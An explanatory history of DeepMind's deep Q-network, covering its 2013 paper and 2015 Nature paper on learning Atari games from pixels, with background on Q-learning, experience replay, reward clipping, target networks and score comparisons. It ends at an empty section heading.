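# DeepMind's Atari-playing deep Q-networks and the claim of one general learning agent, 2013–2015

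## Reinforcement learning, Atari games and the aim of a general agent before 2013

The deep Q-network, or DQN, is a program that learned to play games for the Atari 2600, a home video console of the late 1970s, from the screen's pixels and the score. DeepMind, an artificial intelligence company in London, published a first version in December 2013 and a second in the journal *Nature* in February 2015. DeepMind did not give the program the rules of any game. It began with random joystick moves and adjusted itself according to what happened to the score. DeepMind used the same design and settings for every game, so it presented the work as a step towards a general learning agent, a program that can learn many different tasks without being redesigned for each. Some writers on the dangers of AI took DQN as a sign of how fast the field was moving. Other researchers pointed to the games it could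 not learn and the amount of play it needed.

DQN combined neural networks with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. Both techniques were decades old, but before 2013 many researchers thought they worked poorly together, and they had some evidence for it.

### Learning from a score

In reinforcement learning an *agent*, here the game-playing program, acts in an *environment*, here the game. At each step the environment is in some *state*, the agent picks an *action*, and the environment returns a new state and a number, the *reward*. On the Atari the action is a joystick position with or without the button, and the reward is the change in score. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, compare this to training an animal with food, since the trainer cannot explain the task and can only reward the right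 behaviour. In their example game, the player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show (0, 1 or 2) and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins one head comes up half the time, so "one" is always the best guess. If the coins are biased, another guess may be better, and a good player will learn this from earlier rounds.

The coin game is easy because the reward comes at once and no guess affects the next toss. Neither is true of a video game. Steering a ship away from a bomb scores nothing at that moment, but everything the player scores afterwards depends on it. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) point out in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the first DQN paper, that the feedback on an action in an Atari game may come thousands of steps later.

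So the agent has to add up future rewards, and the usual way is to count later ones for less. The *discounted return* from time $t$ is

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where the discount $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. With a discount of 0.95, Legg and Hutter calculate, a reward of 0.7 that lies ten steps ahead is worth about 0.42 now, and the same reward a hundred steps ahead is worth about 0.004. A rough measure of how far ahead such an agent looks is $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps: 20 steps for 0.95, 100 for 0.99. For a program that makes twelve decisions a second, a discount of 0.99 therefore reaches about eight seconds into the future.

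The *Q-value* of an action in a given state is the total future reward, discounted in this way, that the agent can expect from taking that action and acting as well as possible afterwards. An agent that knew all the Q-values would need no further plan. It would look up the actions open to it and take the one with the highest value. What makes Q-values learnable is a relation between neighbouring ones, the Bellman equation:

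$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a') \,\right]$$

In words: the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ equals the reward $r$ that follows at once, plus the discounted value of the best action $a'$ in the next state $s'$, averaged over whatever chance there is in the game. (The asterisk marks the true values, as opposed to the agent's estimates.)

Q-learning turns this equation into a rule for correcting estimates. Suppose the program estimates that firing now is worth 2.5. It fires, and the score rises by 1. In the next state, the best available action has an estimated value of 2.0, and the discount is 0.99. The right-hand side of the equation is then 1 + 0.99 × 2.0 = 2.98, which is called the *target*. The target exceeds the old estimate by 0.48, which is the *error*, and the program moves its estimate part of the way towards the target. With a step size of 0.1,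 the new estimate is 2.548. The program makes another correction like this after each move.

This update combines a real reward with the program's own guess about the value of the next state. Early in training the guesses are useless. Reliable information comes first from the moments when the program scores points, and it spreads backwards, one step at a time, to the moves that led up to them. The update also uses the best next action, whichever action the program actually takes, so the program can learn the value of good play while playing badly. Specialists call this *off-policy* learning.

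A reinforcement learning program sometimes deliberately takes actions that look worse, because if it always took the action with the highest estimate, it would never find out about the others. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that soon finds a way to earn 0.9 a round and keeps to it with one that spends 80 rounds trying things out, at an average of 0.2, before it settles on a way to earn 1.0. The first agent leads by 90 to 36 after 100 rounds, but the second catches up by round 640 and stays ahead from then on. The common compromise is *epsilon-greedy* exploration, in which the program usually takes the action that looks best but takes a random one with a small probability, epsilon. With an epsilon of 0.05, one move in twenty is random.

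Random moves are good at finding improvements close to what the program already does, but they are almost useless when a reward comes only after many correct actions in a row, which researchers call a *sparse reward*. The Atari joystick allows 18 different actions, so random play produces one particular sequence of ten about once in 3.6 trillion attempts.

### Why neural networks looked like the wrong tool

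In a small problem the program can keep its Q-values in a table, with a cell for every action in every state. An Atari game has far too many states for this. The console's working memory holds only 128 bytes, but those 1,024 bits have $2^{1024}$ possible settings, a number with 309 digits. A table also has separate entries for two screens that differ by a single pixel, so a correction to one doesn't affect the other. Replacing the table with a formula that has adjustable weights lets a correction made on one screen carry over to similar screens.

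The simplest such formula is linear. A researcher picks a list of features, such as "there is something green in the top left corner", and the program learns one weight for each feature and adds up the weights of those present. A neural network consists of layers of simple units, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result through a fixed curve or threshold. Training adjusts all the weights to reduce the error, and the middle layers come to compute features of their own, so the researcher doesn't have to list them.

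The standard neural network design for images is the convolutional network. Its first layer has a set of small filters, for example 8 × 8 pixels each. The network slides each filter across the whole image and records how well the patch at each position matches the filter's weights, which produces a map of where a certain edge or blob occurs. The next layer slides its own filters over these maps to detect combinations, such as two edges that form a corner. The last layers combine everything into the output numbers, which in DQN are the Q-values. Since a filter has the same weights at every position, a network that has learned to detect an alien on the left of the screen can also detect it on the right. Filters also need far fewer weights. A single-channel 8 × 8 filter has 64, while a unit connected to every pixel of a 160 × 210 Atari screen would need 33,600. By 2013 such networks had led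 to breakthroughs in computer vision, but they had learned from large collections of images that people had labelled by hand, whereas a game provides only a score.

Reinforcement learning with a neural network had one famous success, TD-Gammon, which Gerald Tesauro built at IBM. It learned backgammon by playing against itself, starting from random weights. Its network estimated the likely outcome of a board position, and after each move the program shifted its previous estimate towards the next one. This is *temporal-difference learning*, a family of methods which also includes Q-learning. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, reports that a network with 40 units in its middle layer, given only the positions of the pieces, reached a strong intermediate level after 200,000 games. That equalled his earlier program Neurogammon, which had learned from records of expert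 play and used features that encoded expert concepts. When he added those features to the self-taught network, it came close to the best humans. Version 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games against three leading players, and version 2.1 lost a 40-game session to the former world champion Bill Robertie by one point. Tournament players changed a standard opening move because of TD-Gammon's analysis.

Mnih and colleagues recall that early attempts to use TD-Gammon's method for chess, Go and checkers did less well, and that many researchers concluded it worked only in backgammon. Tesauro himself had suggested reasons why backgammon might suit it. Dice push the program into varied positions, so it explores without any special arrangement. They also help ensure that every game ends, even between two random players, and they make the chance of winning change smoothly from one position to the next. Simple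 rules such as "exposed pieces are bad" already give better than beginner play in backgammon, and he doubted that this would hold in chess or Go. In *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, Pollack and Blair trained a network of 4,000 weights by hill-climbing, without temporal-difference learning. They began with a champion whose weights were all zero and let challengers play against it. The result was a competitive backgammon player, which suggests that a good part of TD-Gammon's success came from the game itself.

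The other worry was whether learning was mathematically guaranteed to settle on an answer. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997), in *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, proved that temporal-difference learning with a linear formula does so if the program learns from states in proportion to how often they occur in actual play. They also proved that the estimates can otherwise grow without limit.

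A similar toy case shows how. It has two states, A and B, and no rewards, so the true value of both is zero. The formula has a single weight $w$ and estimates the value of A as $w$ and of B as $2w$. A always leads to B, and B leads back to itself. If the program updates only on the move from A to B, with a discount of 0.99, the target for A is 0.99 × $2w$ = $1.98w$, which is higher than the estimate $w$, so $w$ goes up. But raising $w$ also raises the estimate for B, and hence the next target, so the estimates grow without limit. With a step size of 0.1, a weight that starts at 1 passes 11,000 after a hundred updates. In actual play, the program would visit A once and then stay in B, where each update pulls $w$ slightly back towards zero.

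Tsitsiklis and Van Roy then built a case in which a *nonlinear* formula diverges even when the states come from real play. It has three states and again no costs or rewards, and the estimates spiral outwards from the correct answer of zero. Because neural networks are nonlinear, later writers tended to cite this result against them, but it is weaker than its reputation. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy describe the formula as "somewhat contrived", leave open whether neural networks can diverge in this way, and ask readers to take the example as "a warning rather than a ban". Their analysis also covers only predicting future costs under fixed behaviour, whereas a Q-learning program changes its behaviour as it learns.

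Still, the theorems gave no guarantee for Q-learning with a neural network, which combined a nonlinear formula, targets taken from the program's own estimates, and off-policy learning. Training was also difficult in practice because successive game screens are nearly identical, while neural networks train best on varied and independent examples. According to Mnih and colleagues, most researchers in the field turned to linear formulas, which had better guarantees. Board-game programmers had a blunter objection. In *Learning to Play* (preface dated April 2020), Plaat recalls that colleagues considered neural networks too slow and too inaccurate for games, and that several master's theses by stubborn students had confirmed this. No theorem had removed these doubts by 2013, and DeepMind's main remedy, experience replay (training on random samples of stored past play), gave up the condition that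 the linear proof requires.

### What DeepMind's founders meant by "general"

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Hassabis had designed video games before taking a doctorate in neuroscience. Legg had written his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, on the theory of universal learning agents, under the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. Suleyman had worked in social and policy work. The company's stated mission was to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. Few companies at the time would have put such an aim in writing, and it raises the question of how to measure progress towards it.

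Legg and Hutter had proposed an answer in 2007. They went through definitions of intelligence by psychologists, took out what these had in common, and arrived at one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Reasoning, planning and memory do not appear in it. Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as the *effect* of such capacities, which leaves open how a machine produces it. They then put the sentence into the language of reinforcement learning, where a goal is simply whatever brings reward, and defined the *universal intelligence* of an agent $\pi$ as

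$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in environment $\mu$, and the sum runs over all environments that a computer could generate and whose total reward is bounded. $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that generates the environment, so simpler environments get more weight. Legg and Hutter defend this weighting by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the facts. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) agrees with tying intelligence to performance across a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

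Two features of Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence bear on DeepMind's later claims for DQN. First, they define an agent as any rule that turns the history so far into a next action, and it enters each environment with an empty history. A learning algorithm that starts afresh on every task therefore counts as one agent, even if it carries over nothing it learned from one task to the next. Second, they see intelligence as adapting as quickly as the problem allows. They remark that coping with a problem in the very long run may take little intelligence, since trying a vast number of possible solutions can be enough. DQN fits the first feature well but the second much less well, because it needed so much play.

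Legg and Hutter's formula for intelligence cannot be computed exactly, which limits its use as a yardstick. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Veness tried to turn it into a practical test by using randomly drawn programs as environments. Legg by then listed DeepMind as his affiliation, and the two wrote that without a more precise definition of intelligence, the quest for generally intelligent machines would lack reliable ways to measure progress. The idea remained in use at the company, though the DQN team tested its algorithm on Atari games rather than random programs. The team's 2015 *Nature* article describes its goal as a single algorithm that can develop a wide range of competencies on varied and challenging tasks, calls this a central goal of general artificial intelligence, and cites Legg and Hutter.

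### Atari as the test

Joel Veness, Legg's co-author, also belonged to the group, mostly at the University of Alberta, that turned Atari games into a standard test. The Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) is free software that runs the original games on an ordinary computer, passes the screen to a program, accepts joystick moves in return and reports the change in score as the reward. In *The Arcade Learning Environment*, published in a journal in 2013, Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) argue that a fair test of general competence needs tasks that are varied enough to justify a claim of generality and interesting enough to represent something a program might meet in practice. Somebody other than the researchers should also have made the tasks, since people who design their own tests tend to favour their own methods. They chose Atari because its catalogue of more than 500 commercial games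 met all these requirements. They thought the formal measures, including that of Legg and Veness, had potential but needed much more work before they could rival a large set of existing games.

The hardware also helped, since the screen is 160 by 210 pixels in 128 colours and a modern computer can run a game at up to 6,000 frames a second, a hundred times normal speed. But the games are harder than the toy problems common in research at the time. In Atari *Pong*, for example, predicting the paddle's exact position requires knowing the last 18 actions, because the paddle responds oddly to the joystick.

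Bellemare and colleagues also wanted to stop researchers from tuning a method on the same games they used to report results. They chose their own settings on five games (*Asterix*, *Beam Rider*, *Freeway*, *Seaquest* and *Space Invaders*), then tested on 50 others drawn at random from 123 suitable titles. They recommended running the final method on the test games only once. One of their own methods did reasonably well on the five tuning games but much worse on the rest. Researchers who took up ALE were less strict. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, a group that included three of ALE's four original authors, found in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) that researchers had come to test their programs in very diverse ways.

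Bellemare and colleagues first tried linear learners with hand-designed features. The learning rule was SARSA(λ), which is closely related to Q-learning but computes its target from the action the program actually takes next, rather than the best one. The feature set called Basic divides the screen into 16 × 14 tiles and records whether each of the 128 colours is present in each tile, which makes 28,672 yes-or-no features. BASS reduces the colours to eight and adds every pair of features, so the program can learn that green in one place together with red in another is a good sign. DISCO is designed to detect moving objects and track their positions and speeds. LSH converts the screen into a shorter code, with similar screens mostly getting similar codes. The last set uses the console's memory instead of the screen. Each learner trained for 5,000 games of at most five minutes, or up to 90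 million frames, then played 500 more without learning. Bellemare and colleagues averaged the scores over 30 such runs.

The learning methods only had to beat three players that learn nothing. One moves at random, one holds a single action throughout, and one holds a single action but moves at random 5% of the time. At least one learning method beat all three in 40 of the 55 games. BASS was the best feature set overall, though not in every game, and direct access to the memory gave no advantage over the screen. The tests also included UCT, a search method that tries out future moves in the emulator before choosing one. The emulator gave it a perfect copy of the game, and it took about 15 seconds per decision, so the comparison was not on equal terms, but its scores show how many points were available.

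| Game | Best of the five linear learners | Best player that learns nothing | UCT search |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pong* | −19.0 | −20.8 | 21.0 |
| *Breakout* | 5.2 | 3.0 | 364.4 |
| *Seaquest* | 664.8 | 451.1 | 5,132.4 |
| *Space Invaders* | 250.1 | 270.5 | 2,718.0 |
| *Freeway* | 19.1 | 22.5 | 0.4 |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 10.7 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

The average scores compared here are from Bellemare and colleagues. In *Pong*, where −21 is the worst possible result, the best learner lost almost every point. In *Space Invaders* and *Freeway*, both used for tuning, holding down one action with an occasional random move scored higher than any of the learners. Learning and search both failed in *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game of ladders and traps with very sparse rewards, and Bellemare and colleagues judged that it called for planning far beyond their methods.

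They also had some human scores, from a beginner who had never played an Atari game. The best learner beat the beginner in all five games for which they printed these scores, by 665 to 156 in *Seaquest*. They gave this little weight, noting that people often play without trying to maximise the score and bring knowledge from outside the game that a general program lacks. Because one game counts in single points and another in thousands, they suggested rescaling each score so that a low reference score becomes 0 and a high one becomes 1. DeepMind later rescaled scores the same way to get its human-normalised score, with random play at 0% and a human tester at 100%.

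Neural networks were playing Atari games by 2012, though without Q-learning. Matthew Hausknecht and colleagues at the University of Texas used HyperNEAT, which evolves a population of small networks, each of which sets the weights of a larger network that plays the game. The high scorers survive with small random changes, and the cycle repeats. HyperNEAT avoids the divergence problem because it doesn't train networks toward their own estimates. In 2012 Bellemare and colleagues found its generality hard to judge, because Hausknecht's group had reported on only two games. Mnih and colleagues, who later compared DQN with HyperNEAT, objected that the emulator could replay a game identically from the start, and that networks trained repeatedly on the same sequence were able to exploit design flaws in several games. Researchers later narrowed this loophole with *sticky actions*, a test rule that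 sometimes repeats the player's last move.

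## The December 2013 paper: one design, seven games

On 19 December 2013 Mnih and six colleagues at DeepMind posted the first DQN paper online. They had used Q-learning to train neural networks on seven Atari games: *Beam Rider*, *Breakout*, *Enduro*, *Pong*, *Q\*bert*, *Seaquest* and *Space Invaders*. They trained a separate network from scratch for each game, and Plaat notes that a network trained on one game could not play another well. The method was general, in that they used the same network design and learning rule for every game, and the same settings with one exception.

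For most of the following year, outsiders had little information about the program beyond this paper. A group at the University of Tartu tried to rebuild it from the paper. In Robohub's *Artificial General Intelligence that plays Atari video games* (2014), four members of the group write that the program starts with no information about the aim of the game, the effects of its own moves, or which patches of the screen are objects. The programmers tell it only how many actions the game allows.

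### From the screen to a move

The 2013 DQN converts each colour screen to greyscale, shrinks it, and crops it to a square of 84 × 84 pixels that roughly covers the playing area. This reduces each screen from 100,800 numbers to 7,056. The crop is square because the team's software for running convolutional networks on graphics chips accepted only square images.

Shrinking an image can remove important information. Neuwirth and Riley (2021), in *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models*, describe a version of *Pong* that they wrote for an exhibit. When they halved the resolution, the ball flickered in and out of view along certain paths, and they had to enlarge it. DeepMind used the original games and could not change them this way.

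A single image of *Pong* doesn't show which way the ball is moving, so the program stacks its four most recent images and feeds them to the network together. The first layer of the network slides 16 filters of 8 × 8 pixels over the stack, four pixels at a time. The next layer slides 32 filters of 4 × 4 over the resulting maps, two positions at a time. A layer of 256 units then combines the results, and the last layer produces the Q-values. The network has about 680,000 weights, 98% of them in the connections to the 256 units.

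The last layer has one output for each action the game allows. Some earlier designs took both the screen and an action as input and returned a single Q-value, so the program had to run the whole network once per action. This network gives the values of all the actions, up to 18, in a single run, and the program picks the action with the highest value.

The console draws 60 frames a second, but the 2013 DQN receives only every fourth frame and repeats its last action in between, a technique called *frame skipping*. Running the emulator takes much less computing than running the network, so the program can play roughly four times as many games in the same time. It makes 15 decisions a second, and its stack of four images covers about a fifth of a second of play.

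Mnih and colleagues skipped to every fourth frame in every game except *Space Invaders*, where they noticed that this made the lasers invisible because of the rhythm at which they blink. *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, the team's 2015 *Nature* article, explains that the console could draw only a limited number of moving objects at once, so some games drew certain objects on even frames and others on odd frames. If a laser appears only on odd frames, a program that receives frames 0, 4, 8 and 12 never gets a picture of it, while one that receives frames 0, 3, 6 and 9 gets it in two of the four. The team therefore set the skip to three for *Space Invaders* and reported this as the only setting that differed between games. Their conclusion slightly overstates the result, because it says they adjusted neither the architecture nor the hyperparameters, the settings that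 researchers fix before training. In 2015 the team used a skip of four in every game, after combining each frame with the one before it by keeping the higher value of each pixel.

### Learning from stored play

Training starts with random weights and entirely random moves. The share of random moves, called epsilon, falls linearly from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames and stays at 0.1 for the remaining nine million.

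After each move the program stores a record of four items: the stack of images before the move, the move, the reward, and the stack of images after it. The store, called the *replay memory*, holds the most recent million frames. The program then draws 32 records at random, a *minibatch*, and computes a target for each:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'; \theta)$$

Here $s'$ is the stack of images after the move and $\theta$ is the network's weights. If the move ended the game, the target $y$ is the reward $r$. The program then shifts the weights slightly to reduce the squared error $(y - Q(s,a;\theta))^2$ over the 32 records. This is the Q-learning correction, except that it changes the weights of a network instead of one cell in a table. The 2013 DQN computes the target with the network being trained, whereas the 2015 DQN uses a separate copy.

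The team made 50,000 such updates in about half an hour, or roughly 28 a second. Each network's ten million frames amount to about 46 hours of play at 60 frames a second, or nearly eight days if the team counted only one frame per decision. Mnih and colleagues must have counted that way in 2015, when they equated 50 million frames with around 38 days of play, and the 2013 figure may follow the same count.

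Training on random samples of stored play is called *experience replay*. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces it to Long-Ji Lin in 1992, and the DQN paper cites Lin's 1993 report on robots. Mnih and colleagues give three reasons for using experience replay.

One advantage of a replay memory is that each moment of play can contribute to many corrections, whereas ordinary Q-learning uses it for one and then discards it. The team's pseudocode calls for one minibatch of 32 records after every move, and at that rate the program would draw each record about 32 times before deleting it.

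Another reason is that consecutive moments of a game are so similar that learning from them in order is inefficient. Drawing the records at random breaks up these correlations, so the size and direction of the corrections vary less from one update to the next.

The remaining reason is a feedback loop in which the network's current weights determine how the program plays, and its play determines what it learns from next. If the network gives moving left the highest value, the program goes left, and its next training examples come mostly from the left side of the screen. If the resulting corrections make moving right look better, the program goes right, and the examples switch to that side. The estimates can then get stuck at a poor solution or grow without limit. A large memory contains moves by many earlier versions of the network, so the mix of examples changes slowly.

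Replay trains the network on moves chosen by its earlier versions, which often differ from the moves it now prefers. This requires an off-policy rule, which is why the team chose Q-learning. No proof guaranteed that the estimates would converge, but Mnih and colleagues report no divergence in any of their experiments. The average score fluctuated during training, since a small change in the weights can greatly change which situations the program encounters. They therefore collected a fixed set of screens by random play before training began, and tracked the average of the highest Q-value that the network gave for each. This average rose fairly smoothly in all seven games, which is good evidence that the estimates did not diverge, though it doesn't show that the predictions were right.

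They also followed the predictions through 30 frames of *Seaquest*, a submarine game. The predicted value jumped when an enemy appeared on the left of the screen, peaked as the program's torpedo was about to hit it, and fell back after the enemy disappeared.

The team acknowledged that the replay memory was crude in two respects. It always deleted the oldest records, and it gave every record the same chance of selection, however much there was to learn from it. Prioritised replay, a later method, draws the more informative records more often. *Experience Replay with Random Reshuffling* (2025) addresses a simpler flaw, that independent random draws pick some records more often than others by chance. Its method, which resembles dealing from a shuffled pack, outperformed DQN's sampling method on most games in a set of ten. Replay memory also takes up space. At one byte per pixel, a million of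 DQN's small grey images take about 7 gigabytes, and the original colour screens would take about 100. *Deep Policy Gradient Methods Without Batch Updates, Target Networks, or Replay Buffers* (2024) presents a method that stores no past play, partly because of the burden on small devices. But it is a policy gradient method, which trains a rule for choosing actions instead of always picking the action with the highest Q-value, so it doesn't show that the 2013 DQN could have done without its memory.

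### Every gain counts as one

The highest possible scores in Atari games range from 10 in *Surround* to 89 million in *Video Pinball*, according to *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023). The size of each correction to the network depends on the size of its error, so a step size that suits a game scored in single points would make the corrections far too large in a game scored in thousands. Mnih and colleagues solved this with *reward clipping*, which counts every gain in score during training as +1, every loss as −1 and no change as 0. They reported results using the real scores.

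They recognised that this stops the program from telling a large reward from a small one. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) gives the example of rewards of 1 and 1,000, which look the same to the program even though they may come from very different situations. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that if every reward in a game is a gain of at least one point, the program is learning to score as often as possible instead of as much as possible.

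The effect of clipping depends on the game. It changes nothing in *Pong*, where every point is already +1 or −1. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, which was not among the seven games, it changes which strategy is best. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) gives 25 points for a pellet and at least 100 for a ghost. A player with time for either two pellets or one ghost should take the ghost, but with clipping the pellets count 2 and the ghost 1. Researchers in that study tested a later variant of DQN on 57 games with clipping, without it, and with Pop-Art, a method that rescales the learning targets automatically. The program did not favor ghosts over pellets with clipping, but it learned to hunt ghosts and scored higher with Pop-Art. Performance fell on some other games without clipping, however, because the unclipped scores changed the learning problem. *Adapting to Reward Progressivity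 via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) lists *Bowling*, *Centipede* and *Ms. Pac-Man* as games where clipping is known to do harm.

Reward clipping therefore complicates the claim of a general method. It made the method more general by allowing one step size to work for all the games, but it also built in the assumption that, in Atari games, frequent rewards are a good stand-in for a high score.

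### The scores

Mnih and colleagues compared DQN with random play, a human player and two earlier kinds of linear learner. One was the SARSA learner of Bellemare and colleagues, with whichever feature set did best in each game. The other, by Bellemare, Veness and Bowling, added learned features for the part of the screen that the player controls. Unlike DQN, both subtracted the background and treated each of the 128 colours as a separate channel. Many games give each type of object its own colour, so this is close to giving the program a map of the objects. DQN received only grey images and had to learn to detect objects by itself. During testing, DQN still made one move in 20 at random.

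| Game | Random play | Better of the two linear learners | 2013 DQN | Human player | DQN, human-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Breakout* | 1.2 | 6 | 168 | 31 | 560% |
| *Pong* | −20.4 | −17 | 20 | −3 | 232% |
| *Enduro* | 0 | 159 | 470 | 368 | 128% |
| *Beam Rider* | 354 | 1,743 | 4,092 | 7,456 | 53% |
| *Space Invaders* | 179 | 271 | 581 | 3,690 | 11% |
| *Q\*bert* | 157 | 960 | 1,952 | 18,900 | 10% |
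| *Seaquest* | 110 | 723 | 1,705 | 28,010 | 6% |

The scores are those of Mnih and colleagues, and the last column follows from them.

DQN beat both linear learners in all seven games. It won nearly every point in *Pong*, and in each of the other six games it scored at least twice as much as the better linear learner. These results were strong evidence against the view that neural networks and Q-learning don't work together.

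### Six games or seven

Mnih and colleagues claim in the abstract that DQN beat all previous approaches in six of the seven games, but they write in the main text that it beat the other learning methods in all seven. Both statements are true because the main text refers to the linear learners, while the abstract also includes HyperNEAT, which evolves networks instead of training them and did better than DQN in *Space Invaders*.

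HyperNEAT's score comes from the best single game by its best network, which plays the same game every time, while DQN's main score is an average over many games with some random moves. Mnih and colleagues therefore also reported DQN's best single game. DQN's average beat HyperNEAT's best in six of the seven games, though narrowly in *Pong* (20 against 19) and *Q\*bert* (1,952 against 1,800). The exception was *Space Invaders*, where HyperNEAT reached 1,720 with a hand-made detector that located each type of object. Even without the detector it reached 1,145, above both DQN's average of 581 and its best game of 1,075.

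Experiments by the researchers who built the HyperNEAT player support the team's objection that such a program could exploit one fixed sequence of moves. In *A Neuroevolution Approach to General Atari Game Playing*, Hausknecht, Lehman and colleagues (2014) evolved networks over 15,000 plays of each game. In some runs they replaced the screen with random noise that was identical in every play. A network can do well on such input only by memorising which moves to make when. In *Space Invaders*, a network evolved on noise by NEAT, a related method, scored 1,138, more than DQN scored in its best game. HyperNEAT itself scored 1,251 from the pixels and 809 from noise, so it probably made some use of the picture. A best score from a game that always unfolds identically is weak evidence of how well a program copes with new situations, and DQN's average is a better measure of that.

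The table that Hausknecht and colleagues published in January 2014, a month after the DQN paper, also differs from the figures DeepMind had quoted. For HyperNEAT with object detection, the table gives 1,481 in *Space Invaders* (DeepMind quoted 1,720) and 2,508 in *Seaquest* (DeepMind quoted 920). Against these scores, DQN would have led in five games instead of six, since its best *Seaquest* score was 1,740. Its lead in *Beam Rider* and *Pong* would have been much larger.

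### The human player and the three defeats

Mnih and colleagues wrote that DQN surpassed a human expert in three games. Their expert was one person, and each human score is the median that this player achieved after about two hours of playing the game. The player was much stronger than the beginner whom Bellemare and colleagues had tested, but far from the limit of human play. Hausknecht and colleagues collected the best human scores they could find on a website for Atari players, including 825 in *Breakout* and 3,159 in *Enduro*. DQN's best single-game scores were 225 in *Breakout* and 661 in *Enduro*.

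DQN beat the human player in *Breakout*, *Enduro* and *Pong*. The team described its play in *Beam Rider* as close to human performance, which is generous given that DQN scored 4,092 and the player scored 7,456. Plaat credits the paper with human-level play in six games, but six is the number of games in which DQN beat earlier programs.

In *Q\*bert*, *Seaquest* and *Space Invaders*, DQN's score was about a tenth or less of the way from random play to the human score. Mnih and colleagues explain that these games are harder because they require "a strategy that extends over long time scales". In *Seaquest*, for example, the submarine has to surface before its air runs out, so a player who only shoots at nearby targets soon loses it.

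Discounting makes this explanation plausible. The 2015 DQN used a discount of 0.99, which at 15 decisions a second gives an effective horizon of less than seven seconds. A reward one minute, or 900 decisions, away counts for about a ten-thousandth of its value, so if the 2013 DQN used a similar discount, rewards that distant would have had almost no effect on its choices. But the team did not test this explanation separately from others. Reward clipping may have given the program the wrong priorities in some of these games, and the network may have needed more training.

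## The February 2015 Nature paper: 49 games and a human tester

*Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* appeared in *Nature* on 26 February 2015 and presented the second version of DQN. The paper had nineteen authors, up from seven on the first, and Google now owned DeepMind. The method was still Q-learning with a convolutional network and experience replay, but the test covered 49 games instead of seven, and a professional games tester played all of them for comparison.

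DeepMind again trained a different network on each game, so nothing carried over from one game to the next. Mnih and colleagues used the same network design, learning rule and settings for all 49 games, without the exception they had made for *Space Invaders* in 2013.

### A larger network and a slower target

The 2015 network has three convolutional layers instead of two, with 32 filters of 8 × 8 pixels, 64 of 4 × 4 and 64 of 3 × 3. A layer of 512 units combines their results, and the last layer has one output for each valid action, between 4 and 18 depending on the game. With all 18 actions, the network has about 1.7 million weights, two and a half times as many as in 2013.

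The more important change was the *target network*. In 2013 the program computed its targets with the same network it was training. Mnih and colleagues explain that this is risky because successive screens look almost the same, so an update that raises the estimate for one screen often raises the estimates for the next. The target depends on the highest of those estimates, so it rises too.

In the earlier Q-learning example, one correction raised the estimate for firing from 2.5 to 2.548, towards a target of 2.98. If the same change of weights also raises the best estimate for the next screen from 2.0 to 2.04, the target rises to 3.02, and the remaining error is 0.47 instead of 0.43. Over millions of updates, this shifting of the target can make the values oscillate or grow without limit.

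The 2015 DQN therefore keeps a second copy of the network with older weights, written $\theta^-$, and uses it only to compute targets:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'; \theta^-)$$

The program corrects the main network's weights $\theta$ as before, while the target network's weights $\theta^-$ stay fixed. Every 10,000 steps, or about every 11 minutes of play, it copies the main network's weights into the target network. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) gives this interval. For that paper, three DeepMind researchers, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, retrained DQN under the same conditions later in 2015.

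The toy case with states A and B shows how much a target network helps. Without one, the single weight rose from 1 to more than 11,000 in a hundred updates. With a copy that stays fixed for those hundred updates, the target remains at 1.98 and the weight settles there. When the program refreshes the copy, the target jumps to 3.92 and the weight follows. After ten refreshes the weight is above 900, so the estimates still grow without limit, but much more slowly. Mnih and colleagues claim that the delay makes divergence much less likely, but they don't claim to prove that it cannot happen.

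The program also limits each error to the range from −1 to 1, so an error of 10 changes the weights as much as an error of 1, rather than ten times as much. This *error clipping* is separate from reward clipping, which limits the points the program receives for a move. Rewards of at most 1 can still add up to Q-values above 20 in *Breakout*, so an estimate can be wrong by much more than 1. Mnih and colleagues report that error clipping made training more stable, though they did not list it among the components they tested by removal.

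Training was five times as long as in 2013. Mnih and colleagues give its length as 50 million frames, "around 38 days" of play. They counted one frame per decision, and each decision covers four frames on the screen:

$$\frac{50{,}000{,}000 \times 4}{60 \times 86{,}400} \approx 38.6 \text{ days}$$

The 60 is the number of screen frames per second and the 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. Van Hasselt and colleagues give the length of training as 50 million steps, or 200 million frames. Training on one game took about a week on a single graphics chip, so the program played at roughly five times normal speed. It updated the network every four steps, or 12.5 million times in all, and drew each record from the replay memory about eight times on average.

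### How DeepMind set up the comparison

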